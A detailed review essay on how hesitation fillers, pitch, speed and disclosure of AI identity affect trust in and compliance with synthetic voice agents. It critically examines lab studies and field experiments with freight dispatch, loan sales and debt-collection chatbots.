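*CAPTivating*, the final report on a Stockholm project funded by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, concludes that the harm from disfluency "is not uniform". The experiments support this. A filler in the middle of a sentence makes a speaker sound less sure than one at the start, and false starts and unusual repetitions reduce perceived competence more than common repetitions do. Disfluency has not measurably changed how friendly or agreeable a synthetic speaker seems. None of these experiments compared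 a lone "um" with a lone repetition or false start, so they cannot show which is worst for a speaker's credibility.

The laboratory experiments also used much heavier hesitation than the survey calls suggest is useful. A single "um" in a 14-word sentence about a painting comes to about seven per 100 words, far more than the most successful interviewers used. The laboratory results may therefore apply only to the part of Conrad and colleagues' curve where agreement falls as hesitation increases, and they don't show whether one "um" in a two-minute call does any harm.

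The rating task draws attention to hesitation. Someone who hears the same sentence repeatedly, with the "uh" in different places, and rates how hesitant it sounds each time will soon work out what the researchers have changed. Kirkland, Włodarczak and colleagues left out fluent sentences because they feared that listeners would attend only to whether a disfluency was there. By contrast, a caller who wants a train time hears each answer once and listens mainly for the time.

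Callers also have to decide whether to act on an answer, which none of these experiments measured. The closest measure was the question about learning from the lecturer, which recorded a stated intention with nothing at stake. Someone might rate a hesitant answer two points lower for certainty and still act on it because checking would take too long. The ratings also cannot show whether hesitation improves calibrated trust, because the researchers did not compare correct answers with wrong ones. In the false-start experiment, they deliberately used only true statements so that listeners would not judge the speaker by the facts.

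Silence also means something different to a person waiting for a reply. An "um" in a clip interrupts a sentence that could have run smoothly, but on a call it may replace several seconds of silence in which the caller wonders whether the line has dropped, and it at least shows that the agent is still there. The Stockholm researchers themselves argue in KTH's *STANCE*, a summary of work from 2020 to 2025, that tests of conversational voices should take account of the context of use. For hesitation, that means letting people talk to the voice, as researchers in Dublin did with a hesitating agent.

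## Conversations with a hesitating agent

People who overhear a hesitating voice usually rate it as less sure and less competent, but people who talk with one may judge it differently. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues at University College Dublin (2025) had people play an online game with a voice agent that either hesitated or spoke fluently. Afterward, players rated the hesitating agent as more competent and dependable than the fluent one, although the researchers had expected hesitation to make it seem less competent.

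### The naming game

Each player saw a five-by-five grid containing simple drawings, such as a bone, a hammer and a moon. The player and the agent took turns naming objects. The player named an object marked with a red box for the agent to pick out, and then the agent named an object for the player to click on. Both could supposedly see the objects on white squares, but only the player could see those on grey squares, and black squares covered the objects that only the agent could see. The game lasted 24 turns, after six practice turns.

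The agent consisted of prerecorded clips of a synthetic Irish voice, so it could not respond to anything the player said. Before the game, a screen reading "Finding partner..." appeared for 30 seconds to make the agent seem like an independent partner. The fluent version named each object, while the disfluent version said "uh" or "um" before naming it.

Players filled in a questionnaire before and after the game. Nine items covered competence and dependability, six human-likeness, and three conversational flexibility. Players had not heard the agent before the game, so their first answers reflected what they expected of voice agents in general.

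The two groups began with similar expectations. Among the 30 people who played with the fluent agent, the score for competence and dependability then fell by 5.68 times its standard error (a measure of chance variation). Among the 26 who played with the disfluent agent, it changed by 0.22 times its standard error. The disfluent agent therefore roughly met people's expectations, while the fluent one fell short of them. Scores for human-likeness and flexibility showed no significant differences.

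This is one experiment with small groups. The paper reports 61 participants, but its analysis covers 56. The two agents differed only in their hesitations, so accuracy does not explain the disfluent agent's better score. Players had nothing to lose by following either agent and could not check or reject a name, so the result concerns perceived trustworthiness and does not show whether people would rely on the agent.

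Jacka and colleagues also tested whether hesitation changes how people speak to an agent. On some turns, there was also a larger version of the marked object. If both partners could see a large bone and a small one, the player needed to say "small bone". If the large bone was on a grey square, the agent couldn't see it, so the word "small" was unnecessary. Players said "small" far more often in both cases than when there was only one bone.

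The researchers had predicted that a hesitating agent would make players think harder about what it could see, and so leave out the unnecessary word "small". If anything, players used the word more with the hesitating agent, but the estimate was so uncertain that hesitation may have had no effect on their speech.

### Fillers in Alexa's small talk

A much larger experiment had already found that people liked fillers in conversation. In a 2019 conference talk recorded by SuperLectures, researchers from the University of California, Davis, described changes to a chatbot that anyone with an Amazon Alexa device could talk to. For two weeks in late 2018, some users heard fillers such as "um" at the start of some of Alexa's turns, some heard lively interjections such as "Wow!", and others heard both or neither. More than 5,000 people took part from home and rated their conversation from one to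 five when it ended.

Users at home gave conversations without fillers or interjections an average rating of about 2.8. Fillers and interjections each raised the rating, and together they raised it by about 0.75. The researchers then played short scripted dialogues to people recruited online, who rated Alexa as less likeable and less engaged when it used fillers. The researchers suggest that fillers bother people listening in more than people taking part. But unlike the users at home, the listeners heard every version of the same dialogue, so the fillers would have stood out.

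The gain among users is also less certain than it appears. The analysis included only conversations of at least ten turns and, in the groups with additions, only those in which an addition occurred. Fillers appeared in about 8% of turns, so if they had been placed at random, roughly 40% of ten-turn conversations would have contained none. Instead, they appeared when Alexa changed the subject, answered a question about itself or acknowledged something the user had said. The analysis therefore excluded conversations in which none of this happened from the filler group but kept them in the comparison group, so the two groups may have differed in more than fillers.

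In the Q&A after the talk, the speaker said that conversations with more fillers did not seem to get higher ratings. The team had not tested whether the benefit lasts once the novelty wears off. The conversations were also small talk about films and animals, where users had little reason to care whether Alexa was right.

### Fillers that cover a delay

Voice agents use fillers to cover the time they need to find an answer, which was one of Google's reasons for putting them in Duplex, its telephone booking system. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes an open full-duplex model that speaks a prepared message while it uses an outside tool. The developer writes a message for each tool and can make it long enough to fill the expected wait. Recent experiments show that fillers can make a delay more acceptable, but not that they increase trust in the agent.

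In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people in virtual reality talked freely with nine characters, including a shop manager and a hotel receptionist. A language model generated the characters' replies, which came after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, the character stood idle, had a loading icon above its head, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". The gesture and phrase made the character seem quicker to respond at the two longer delays, but not at the shortest.

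Participants also rated whether each character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". When the character stood idle, they rated it lower after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5. The type of filler had a small overall effect on this rating, but the gesture and phrase together were not significantly better than no filler at any single delay. They also did not significantly increase people's willingness to talk to the character again. Because one question covered three qualities, the experiment could have missed a change in reliability alone.

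In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people interviewed virtual job applicants who took two, four or eight seconds to answer. Some applicants made thinking gestures during the wait and said "hhm" at every third question. Participants rated these applicants' response time as more appropriate than that of applicants who did neither (5.83 out of seven against 4.04) and found them more natural (4.71 against 3.75). They also said they were more likely to hire them (5.38 against 4.33). The hiring difference is large enough to matter if it is real, but it was not statistically significant, and 24 people are too few to settle the question.

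Earlier experiments summarised by Gonzales and colleagues had conflicting results on whether fillers make an agent seem competent. In one, fillers that suited the question made an agent seem more competent. In another, voice agents that used fillers seemed less intelligent. In a third, on sales, fillers made customers suspicious of an ulterior motive and less inclined to buy.

The characters in virtual reality moved as well as spoke, but an agent on the telephone can't use gestures. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) tested gestures and spoken fillers separately by having 18 people chat with a virtual friend in a café, with waits of about two seconds. Participants found fillers more distracting than gestures (2.78 against 1.89 out of five). The friend also seemed more alive to them when it gestured (4.22) than when it used fillers (3.44) or did nothing (3.67).

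But the software chose each filler at random from a list of 24, regardless of what the participant had just said, and some participants found the result unnatural. The wait was also short. When Maslych and colleagues asked which part of the longer fillers had helped more, 16 people chose the gestures, 14 chose the voice and 24 said both helped equally.

Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking While Speaking*, tested fillers that suited the conversation, in an agent with no body. In their system, a small, fast model starts talking at once with a relevant phrase while a larger model works out the answer. The small model then rephrases the larger model's findings. For ordinary questions, the small model had its first sentence ready in about half a second, while the larger model took about three seconds. When the system had to search an email inbox, the larger model took more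 than seven seconds.

Eighteen people compared this system with a large model that answered alone. They rated it higher for speed (4.24 out of five against 3.46) but lower for naturalness (3.83 against 4.41), and were about equally satisfied with both (3.81 and 3.80). For questions that required a database, 12 of the 18 liked it best. The preference was weaker for the email tasks, which had longer waits and more fillers. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a long run of fillers may be worse than silence. None of the eight rating questions was about trust.

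### Why hesitation might make an agent seem dependable

Even if fillers mainly make waiting easier, that does not explain the Dublin result, because the fluent agent did not keep players waiting. Players may have trusted the agent because "um" made it seem human. The human-likeness scores do not support this, but with 56 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited the game. Players knew that each partner could see things the other couldn't, so a partner that sometimes said "um" may have seemed more aware of this difficulty than one that never hesitated. If this is right, hesitation should stop helping in a version of the game where both partners can see every object.

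Players may also have heard "um" as a sign of effort. Some evidence for this comes from text chat. WSN (2026), New York University's student newspaper, reports an experiment in which 240 people rated a chatbot's answers as more useful and intelligent when they arrived more slowly, although the answers were the same. The researchers' paper, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), cites similar findings about image generators, whose users thought a longer wait meant the AI was "thinking harder". In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot display its thinking also tended to see the time it took as a sign of effort. They described more trust in its suggestions when it presented itself as an expert.

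The evidence from speech is less encouraging. In Maslych and colleagues' experiment, longer waits made characters seem less competent, perhaps because people expect a spoken reply within a second or two. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* describes a robot that reasoned aloud while it worked on a task with a person. People's trust in the robot rose during the task by about the same amount whether or not it reasoned aloud. Replacing each "um" in the Dublin game with a silence of the same length would help to show whether players infer effort from the delay alone. If they do, the silent version should score about as well.

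A third explanation is that the fluent agent disappointed people. A smooth voice may lead players to expect a more capable partner than a hesitant voice would, and a set of recordings cannot meet that expectation. Researchers could test this by asking for ratings after the first few turns as well as at the end. If this explanation is right, the fluent agent's ratings should start high and then fall, and they should fall less if the agent can respond to what players say.

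Hesitation may also have made the agent easier to follow. In Dall and colleagues' experiments, real disfluencies helped listeners, but those in a synthetic voice did not. The Dublin voice was based on spontaneous speech, so its hesitations may have helped. If they did, players should click on the right object sooner after hearing its name when the name follows an "um" than when it follows a silence.

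These tests would still not show whether taking part in the conversation changes people's judgement. To test this, researchers could play recordings of the Dublin games to people who had not taken part and give them the same questionnaire. If those listeners rated the disfluent agent below the fluent one, the difference between their ratings and the players' would come from being the agent's partner rather than from the voice or the task.

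## Pitch, pace and pausing in agents' voices

*What makes a conversational agent sound trustworthy?* (Yu and Levitan, 2024) tested how pitch, speed and loudness affect how trustworthy synthetic speech sounds. It used questions from emotional support conversations, such as "How is your life at the moment?", because people need some trust in a speaker before they will answer them. Amazon's text-to-speech software spoke the questions in one male and one female voice, at three levels of pitch, three of speed and five of loudness. This produced 90 combinations and 900 clips of about two seconds each. 210 people recruited online rated the clips from one to five for trustworthiness and several other qualities, with five people rating each clip.

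Listeners rated high-pitched clips as more trustworthy than low-pitched ones. The five highest-rated combinations averaged between 4.02 and 4.13, and all used the medium or slow speed. The five lowest-rated averaged between 2.90 and 3.14, and all used the fast speed.

The "fast" setting was very fast, however, averaging 294 words a minute for the female voice and 321 for the male voice, or about five words a second. The most successful pace in Benkí and colleagues' survey calls, about 3.5 words a second, was close to Yu and Levitan's slow setting. Their experiment therefore shows that an agent can talk too fast, but gives little evidence on whether a slightly faster voice would help.

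The raters also agreed only slightly with one another (0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement). Averages over many clips can still reveal a pattern, but they don't reliably predict how any one caller will react. Voices rated more trustworthy also tended to be rated more natural, lively and respectful. After hearing two seconds of speech, raters may have formed only one general impression, and the fast clips may have scored lower mainly because they sounded unnatural.

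### Why findings on pitch disagree

Yu and Levitan's result seems to conflict with that of Kirkland and colleagues, whose synthetic speaker sounded more confident at a lower pitch. Both could be right, since a higher voice may sound friendlier and a lower one more confident, and people could trust a voice for either quality.

*How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) reviewed 24 studies found in searches up to January 2024 and concluded that results on pitch alone are inconclusive. Of the ten studies of voice agents it lists, six found more trust with higher pitch, one found less, and three found no reliable effect.

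That count overstates the case for a high voice. Two of the ten studies analysed the pitch of the person replying to the agent, not the agent's own. Of the five remaining positive results, one concerned the range of pitch rather than its average. In two others, the high-pitched voice was also faster, and the last two used recordings of women who differed in accent as well as pitch. Two studies mainly shifted the average pitch of synthetic voices, and neither found a reliable effect on trust. Yu and Levitan's experiment, which the review does not cover, is thus unusual in finding an effect of pitch when speed and loudness varied separately.

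Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues think the setting explains much of the disagreement. In a simulated fire emergency, people trusted an urgent voice, which was fast, high and varied, more than a calm one. For advice on mental wellness, the results tended to favour a lower, slower and quieter voice. The explanation is plausible, but only two or three studies cover each setting, and they differ in many other ways. The reviewers advise designers of health agents to try a low, slow, soft voice, although they report that neither of the two health studies found a significant effect of these features on trust.

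In a later study by the same researchers, *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), 180 listeners in the UK rated six human and six synthetic voices saying everyday sentences such as "Hi, the shops are still open." Each set of six included White, Black and south Asian speakers. Listeners tended to rate higher-pitched voices and faster speech as more trustworthy, while variation in pitch made no reliable difference.

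Here "faster" meant something quite different from Yu and Levitan's fast setting. Most speakers took about 1.5 seconds to say seven syllables, an ordinary pace, and the slowest took 2.7 seconds, so listeners may simply have disliked unusually slow speech. The statistical model also used ten acoustic measures to explain ratings of only twelve speakers. If listeners liked one high-pitched speaker for another reason, that preference could easily appear in the model as an effect of pitch.

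Listeners rated the synthetic voices as more trustworthy than people speaking in their normal tone. When the human speakers tried to sound trustworthy, only the White speakers scored higher than the synthetic voices. Five years earlier, *The Human Takes It All* (Kühne, Fischer and Zhou, 2020) found that listeners rated a human voice as more trustworthy than either of two synthetic ones. TTS has improved since then, but recording conditions may also have contributed to the reversal. In the later experiment, the human speakers recorded themselves at home on their own computers, while the synthetic voices came straight from the software.

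Tone of voice as a whole may matter more than pitch or speed alone. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025) asked 40 Chinese listeners to rate statements spoken in a confident or doubtful tone by people and by AI copies of their voices. The confident tone raised ratings for both, but more for the copies, especially on social qualities. Listeners rated sixteen qualities, including trustworthiness.

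Human voices that sounded more expressive also seemed more appealing, but Chen and colleagues found no such link for their AI copies. They suggest that listeners treat AI voices as outsiders and so give them less credit for sounding expressive.

### Stress on the right word

Good prosody also depends on what the listener already knows. If a traveller asks, "Does the last train leave at ten?", a clerk would answer, "No, it leaves at *eleven*." An agent that stressed "leaves" instead would sound as if it had misunderstood the question, even though its words were correct. A TTS system that receives only the text of the reply can easily make this mistake, because the text does not show which part is new to the listener.

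Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, tested a voice agent that adjusted its prosody to what the user already knew. An agent recommended a camera to each of the 212 participants, and the researchers then measured how favourably they viewed the brand. The voice agent with adjusted prosody was more persuasive than a text agent. This advantage was statistically explained by how human the agent seemed and how far its advice seemed tailored to the participant.

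The experiment also included an ordinary synthetic voice, and a comparison with that voice would isolate the effect of emphasis. In their summary of the results, Voorveld and colleagues report an advantage over text but none over the ordinary voice. The finding therefore supports well-spoken advice over written advice, but is weaker evidence that stressing the right word persuades people. A better opinion of a camera brand is also not the same as trust in the agent, and participants did not have to buy anything.

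Even a large change of voice may have little effect on persuasion. In an experiment reported in *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked on the telephone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers gave all the agents the same prompt and randomly assigned each one a male or female voice. The voice's gender made no overall difference to how persuasive the agents were, although male and female voices usually differ in pitch by far more than a developer would vary a single voice.

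### The most human voice and the preferred one

Developers often judge a synthetic voice by how human it sounds, assuming callers will like it better. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, using recordings of actors improvising calls to airlines, banks, restaurants and other businesses. They chose 120 turns, with a median length of 14 words, spoken by actors playing customer-service representatives.

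Six commercial TTS systems then spoke each turn from its transcript. The researchers gave the systems no instructions about delivery and no information about the rest of the call. They used eight voices from each system, half of them female, and passed all the audio through a simulated telephone line.

On each trial, listeners heard the customer's previous turn and then two agents giving the same reply. One group answered the question "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" In the first study, 455 listeners compared TTS systems with one another. In the second, 199 listeners compared a system with the actor's original recording, without being told that either agent might be human. Both agents used the same words, so any preference must come from their voices and delivery, and the results don't show whether adding an "um" would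 help.

Girard and colleagues ranked the systems with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. The model gives each clip a strength, *s*, and predicts the listener's choice from the difference between the two strengths:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%. In this version, a clip's strength depends on the TTS system, the voice, the recording and how much the listener likes that system. The model also allows for listeners who tend to choose the agent that speaks first, or the one that speaks second.

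For example, Rime's system had an estimated 68% chance of beating an average system on human-likeness, and Google's had a 33% chance. If the average system has a strength of zero, Rime's strength is ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, and Google's is ln(0.33/0.67), or −0.71. Putting the difference of 1.46 into the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.46), or 0.81, so a typical listener would say that Rime sounded more human than Google about 81% of the time. On preference, both systems had an estimated 49% chance of beating an average one, so their strengths are equal and a typical listener would prefer Rime to Google 50% of the time.

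The table shows these estimates for the four systems whose positions changed most between the two questions.

| System | Chance of beating an average system on human-likeness | Chance of beating an average system on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The rise for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. Some systems ranked similarly on preference and human-likeness. OpenAI's system came last on both, and Cartesia's came first on preference and almost tied with Rime's for first on human-likeness.

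The comparison with the actors showed a wider gap. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human in 19% of trials but preferred to talk to it in 36%. They preferred Cartesia's system to the actor in 49% of trials (margin of error 42% to 57%), although they still found the actor more human. Girard and colleagues point out that a bored or curt representative may sound more human than an enthusiastic one, but customers may not prefer that representative.

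Results also depended heavily on which voice a system used. The spread among voices within a system was about three-quarters as large as the spread among systems. For Deepgram, the standard deviation among voices on human-likeness was 0.84 on the model's scale. By the formula above, a Deepgram voice one standard deviation above the company's average would be judged more human-like than the average voice about 70% of the time. Google's voices hardly differed. Most of the Edinburgh and Stockholm experiments used only one voice, so they cannot separate the effect of the system from that of the voice. Girard and colleagues therefore recommend sampling many voices and treating them as random effects.

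### Faster speech, fewer pauses and livelier pitch

Girard and colleagues also measured seven features of delivery to see which were associated with listeners' choices. On both questions, listeners tended to choose the agent that spoke faster and paused less often between clauses. Pauses inside clauses, which sound more like hesitation, had no reliable association with either choice.

The result on speed fits the earlier experiments better than it appears to. The TTS systems spoke at their normal settings, so the faster of two clips was probably brisk but far below the 300 words a minute that Yu and Levitan's raters disliked. Together, the experiments suggest that listeners like a fairly quick voice up to some speed, but they don't establish what that speed is.

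When choosing whom to talk to, listeners also favoured more varied pitch and a sharper fall at the end of the turn. The preference for a falling ending agrees with Brennan and Williams and with Goupil and colleagues, whose listeners heard doubt in a rising one. Pitch variation was the only feature whose effect differed reliably between the two questions. A given advantage in pitch variation multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.25 times as much for preference as for human-likeness. The seven features did not include average pitch, so the results do not settle the argument over high and low voices.

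These are correlations, so the faster or livelier clips may also have been better in ways the seven measures didn't capture. To test whether speed itself matters, researchers would have to speed up a single voice without changing anything else, as Kirkland and colleagues did in their study of confidence.

Software that scores naturalness could not replace the listeners. Girard and colleagues tried UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, three neural networks trained to predict how natural people will find a recording. Clips with higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 scores were less likely to seem human to listeners, and NISQA scores were not associated with human-likeness. None of the programs reliably predicted which voices listeners preferred, and all three scored the actors below every TTS system. Removing the simulated telephone line did not help. A developer who chose voices by these scores could reject the ones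 that callers would find most human. Training a voice on listeners' preferences would also reward something other than human-likeness.

These studies measured preference rather than trust. Listeners heard an agent speak one short turn in somebody else's call, then imagined talking to it. They did not rate its honesty or competence, rely on its answer or give it any information. A customer might well prefer to talk to the cheerful agent about a delayed pizza but want the duller one to handle a disputed bank payment.

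Varied pitch made listeners more willing to talk to an agent, but it had no reliable relation to trustworthiness in the British experiment with twelve voices. Conrad and colleagues' survey calls are only a rough comparison, but they also give no sign that varied pitch increases compliance, since pitch varied most in the least successful group.

### Adding a voice to written answers

The largest experiment on voice and trust, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024), compared chatbot answers with and without a voice. In it, 2,165 American adults asked what looked like an AI chatbot twenty set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking, and received scripted answers. Everyone saw the answers as text, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot called itself "I" or "the system", which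 made a difference on only a few topics.

The voice made people anthropomorphise the chatbot more, rating it as more natural, human-like and conscious. They also rated its answers as more accurate, although the answers were identical. But the voice did not change how trustworthy they found the chatbot overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

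The finding on accuracy is less secure than the published figures suggest. Its reported standard error is 0.004, while those for risk and checking are 0.03 and 0.04, even though all three analyses compare the same groups of people. The software may not have fitted the accuracy model properly. With a standard error like the other two, the effect of about 0.1 would be roughly 2.5 to 3.3 times its standard error, which would still be some evidence of a real effect, but not near-certainty.

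When participants were randomly assigned, the voice raised anthropomorphism but not overall trustworthiness. People who anthropomorphised the chatbot more also tended to find it more trustworthy, but this correlation is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. It does not show that making an agent seem human increases trust, because the anthropomorphism questionnaire asked how competent the chatbot seemed, so the two ratings partly measured the same thing.

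This design can show the effect of adding one particular voice to written answers, but not which quality of the voice mattered or whether a more human voice would have had a larger effect. Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024), in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, addressed the second question more directly by varying how human an assistant's voice sounded while it worked with a team of people. They found no significant effect on how trustworthy or intelligent the assistant seemed.

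### Enjoyment and a sense of security

People might become less careful with an agent because they enjoy using it, without deciding that it is trustworthy. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, University of Kansas, October 2026) reports a survey of 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link to perceived risk once the analysis took enjoyment into account.

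Andrew Chen, the business professor who led the research, thinks people use their feelings as a shortcut because they cannot inspect the technology. A user who feels comfortable with an assistant thinks less about what it does with recordings. Perceived risk also fell more steeply at higher levels of comfort.

The survey cannot establish this order of events. Chen's team used structural equation modelling, which estimates a network of links between survey answers. The researchers choose the direction of each link from their theory, and the method tests how well the network fits the answers. But people who worry little about security may enjoy their assistants more as a result, and people who like gadgets may score high on enjoyment and low on worry whatever the voice sounds like. The headline's claim that human-like design "helps users disregard" risks is stronger than the evidence supports.

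Human-likeness in Chen's survey includes an assistant's appearance and personality as well as its voice, so the results cannot be attributed to pitch, pausing or any other vocal cue. A user who sees little risk in an assistant may also be right, if the assistant is secure. To test Chen's explanation, researchers would need to randomly assign people a more or less enjoyable voice, ask them for something they ought to protect, such as a password, and record whether they hand it over.

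## Doing what a voice agent asks

YunYou Freight, a company that matches truck drivers with loads, uses a chatbot to phone drivers and offer them work. In a field experiment in China, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*) randomly assigned about 11,000 drivers to receive a call from one of six versions of this chatbot. They varied the fillers in its speech and recorded how drivers responded to the offer.

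In the plain version, the agent introduced itself as YunYou's dispatcher, asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, described a load and asked whether the driver could take it. A second version added fillers, mostly before the greeting and the place names, as in "Are you still running recently, that, uh… from Shenzhen to Shanghai?" A third added interjections such as "super!" and "mm-hmm", and a fourth used both. In two more versions, one otherwise plain and one with both fillers and interjections, the agent began by telling the driver that it was an AI.

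About 85% of drivers responded to the plain version, 35% showed some intention of taking the load, and 50% gave the chatbot information. The table shows how much the results for the other versions differed from these figures, in percentage points, according to the study's online appendix. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Version | Responded | Showed intention | Gave information |
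|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is an AI | −11.1 | +0.8* | −2.9* |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 | +2.4* |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 | +10.6 |
| Fillers and interjections | +7.3 | +13.3 | +8.6 |
| Fillers and interjections, says it is an AI | +1.8* | +15.0 | +7.5 |

Fillers alone raised the share of drivers who showed intention from about 35% to 55%. Adding interjections lowered it by six points, so more human touches did not always make the chatbot do better.

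Intention is a weak form of compliance. The chatbot quoted no price and left the negotiation to a human dispatcher, so a driver who said yes had agreed to little more than another call. Xu and colleagues also graded intention as high, middling or low, and the sample sizes in their appendix imply that only 265 of the roughly 5,000 interested drivers had high intention. When drivers with weaker interest are excluded, fillers raised the share with high intention from about 4% to 7%, and no other version raised it significantly. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's university, reports that drivers accepted more orders, but the experiment did not count completed orders.

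When Xu and colleagues included calls from before the experiment and adjusted for the day of the call, the gain from fillers fell from 19.7 points to 12.0, which is still large. The gain from interjections was no longer significant.

### How far the experiment isolates "um"

The appendix gives one sample call for each version, and the wording differs in more than the fillers. In the filler version, the chatbot says it will have the dispatcher call to discuss the price, then adds "alright?" The plain version and the one with interjections don't include this question. Because it invites a yes, it could raise agreement even without the fillers. If every driver in the filler group heard it, the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the fillers.

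The categories also overlap. Xu and colleagues counted "then" and "huh" as fillers and "eh" and "uh" as interjections, although a Mandarin speaker may use "eh" and "uh" to hesitate. Drivers in the interjection group may therefore have heard hesitation too, so the difference between the two groups does not isolate the effect of hesitation.

The sample call from the freight experiment has about four fillers in a little over 100 words, judging by the English translation. That rate would put it among the most hesitant of Conrad and colleagues' survey calls, where agreement was less common than in calls with only a few fillers. The freight experiment had no version with fewer fillers, so it cannot show whether moderate hesitation would have worked even better, but its result adds to the doubts about the survey curve.

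Xu and colleagues suggest that fillers made drivers trust the chatbot more, citing the information drivers gave as evidence. In one sample call, a driver who did not need the load still told the chatbot where the truck was and where it was heading. Some of the 10.6-point increase in information sharing comes from more drivers responding at all, because a driver who hangs up reveals nothing. If the additional drivers who responded were as forthcoming as the others, they would account for about four of those points. The rest could reflect trust, or a more relaxed conversation about facts that drivers had no reason to hide.

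### When people know the caller is a machine

Drivers who heard the fillers may have taken the chatbot for a person. Among drivers who heard both fillers and interjections, being told that the chatbot was an AI lowered the response rate by 5.5 points but did not significantly change intention. If the chatbot had gained its extra agreement by passing as human, telling drivers it was an AI should have removed much of that gain.

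This argument has two weaknesses. The chatbot described itself as an AI but then said "I am the dispatcher", so some drivers may have been unsure what they were talking to. Also, no version that disclosed it was an AI used fillers alone, so it is unclear whether the "uh" or the livelier interjections kept calls going after the disclosure.

Disclosure had a much larger negative effect in an earlier sales experiment. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human employee. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and the call offered a loan renewal. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed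 that it was a chatbot before the conversation began, purchases fell by 79.7%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. Revealing the machine's identity later in the call did less harm. Luo and colleagues varied what customers believed about the caller and kept the vocal cues the same. If an "um" helps only by making a machine pass as human, their result implies that it cannot raise sales by more than the difference between the undisclosed and the disclosed chatbot. That difference is so large that the limit rules out very little.

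The freight drivers may have minded less because they had registered with YunYou to find loads, and an AI can pass on the details of a load as well as a person can. Someone deciding whether to borrow money has more reason to care who is giving the advice. In the freight experiment, the admission by itself drove away 11% of drivers without reducing intention, which suggests most of those who left would have turned the load down anyway.

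### Debts, sales and job interviews

The other field experiments vary the caller or the caller's tone, but not hesitation. They show how much it can matter who or what is speaking, but not how much of that effect, if any, comes from saying "um".

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who had fallen behind on loans from a Chinese consumer finance company. The company's AI callers had a voice that was easy to recognise as synthetic. They sorted each borrower's reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, so they were much less flexible than current speech models.

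The company randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first few days of collection (days two to five after the due date) and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. Human callers then took over all the AI's cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank further over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

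Human callers phoned borrowers more often than the AI did, so Choi and colleagues also compared only the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a person, so the synthetic voice did not put them off immediately. But the AI's conversations were 31 seconds shorter, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to do so than those who promised a person.

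Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, or less ashamed of breaking one. In that case, a more natural voice would help only if borrowers forgot, or never realised, that it was artificial. The experiment can't test this, because the human callers differed from the AI in nearly every way. They could depart from their templates, respond to a borrower's circumstances and earn more by collecting more.

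*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments with a loan collection firm, in which AI callers did not disclose that they were AI and followed instructions about which emotions to display. They collected 49% to 94% more than human employees when the emotion suited the case, which meant being pleasant to borrowers who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. When the emotion didn't suit the case, they did worse than the employees because they followed the instructions anyway.

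Disclosure may explain some of the contrast with Choi and colleagues' result, since one group of borrowers could tell they were talking to a machine and the other may not have known. But the firms and scripts differed too. The experiment also doesn't isolate prosody, because an instruction to be stern can change the words as well as the tone.

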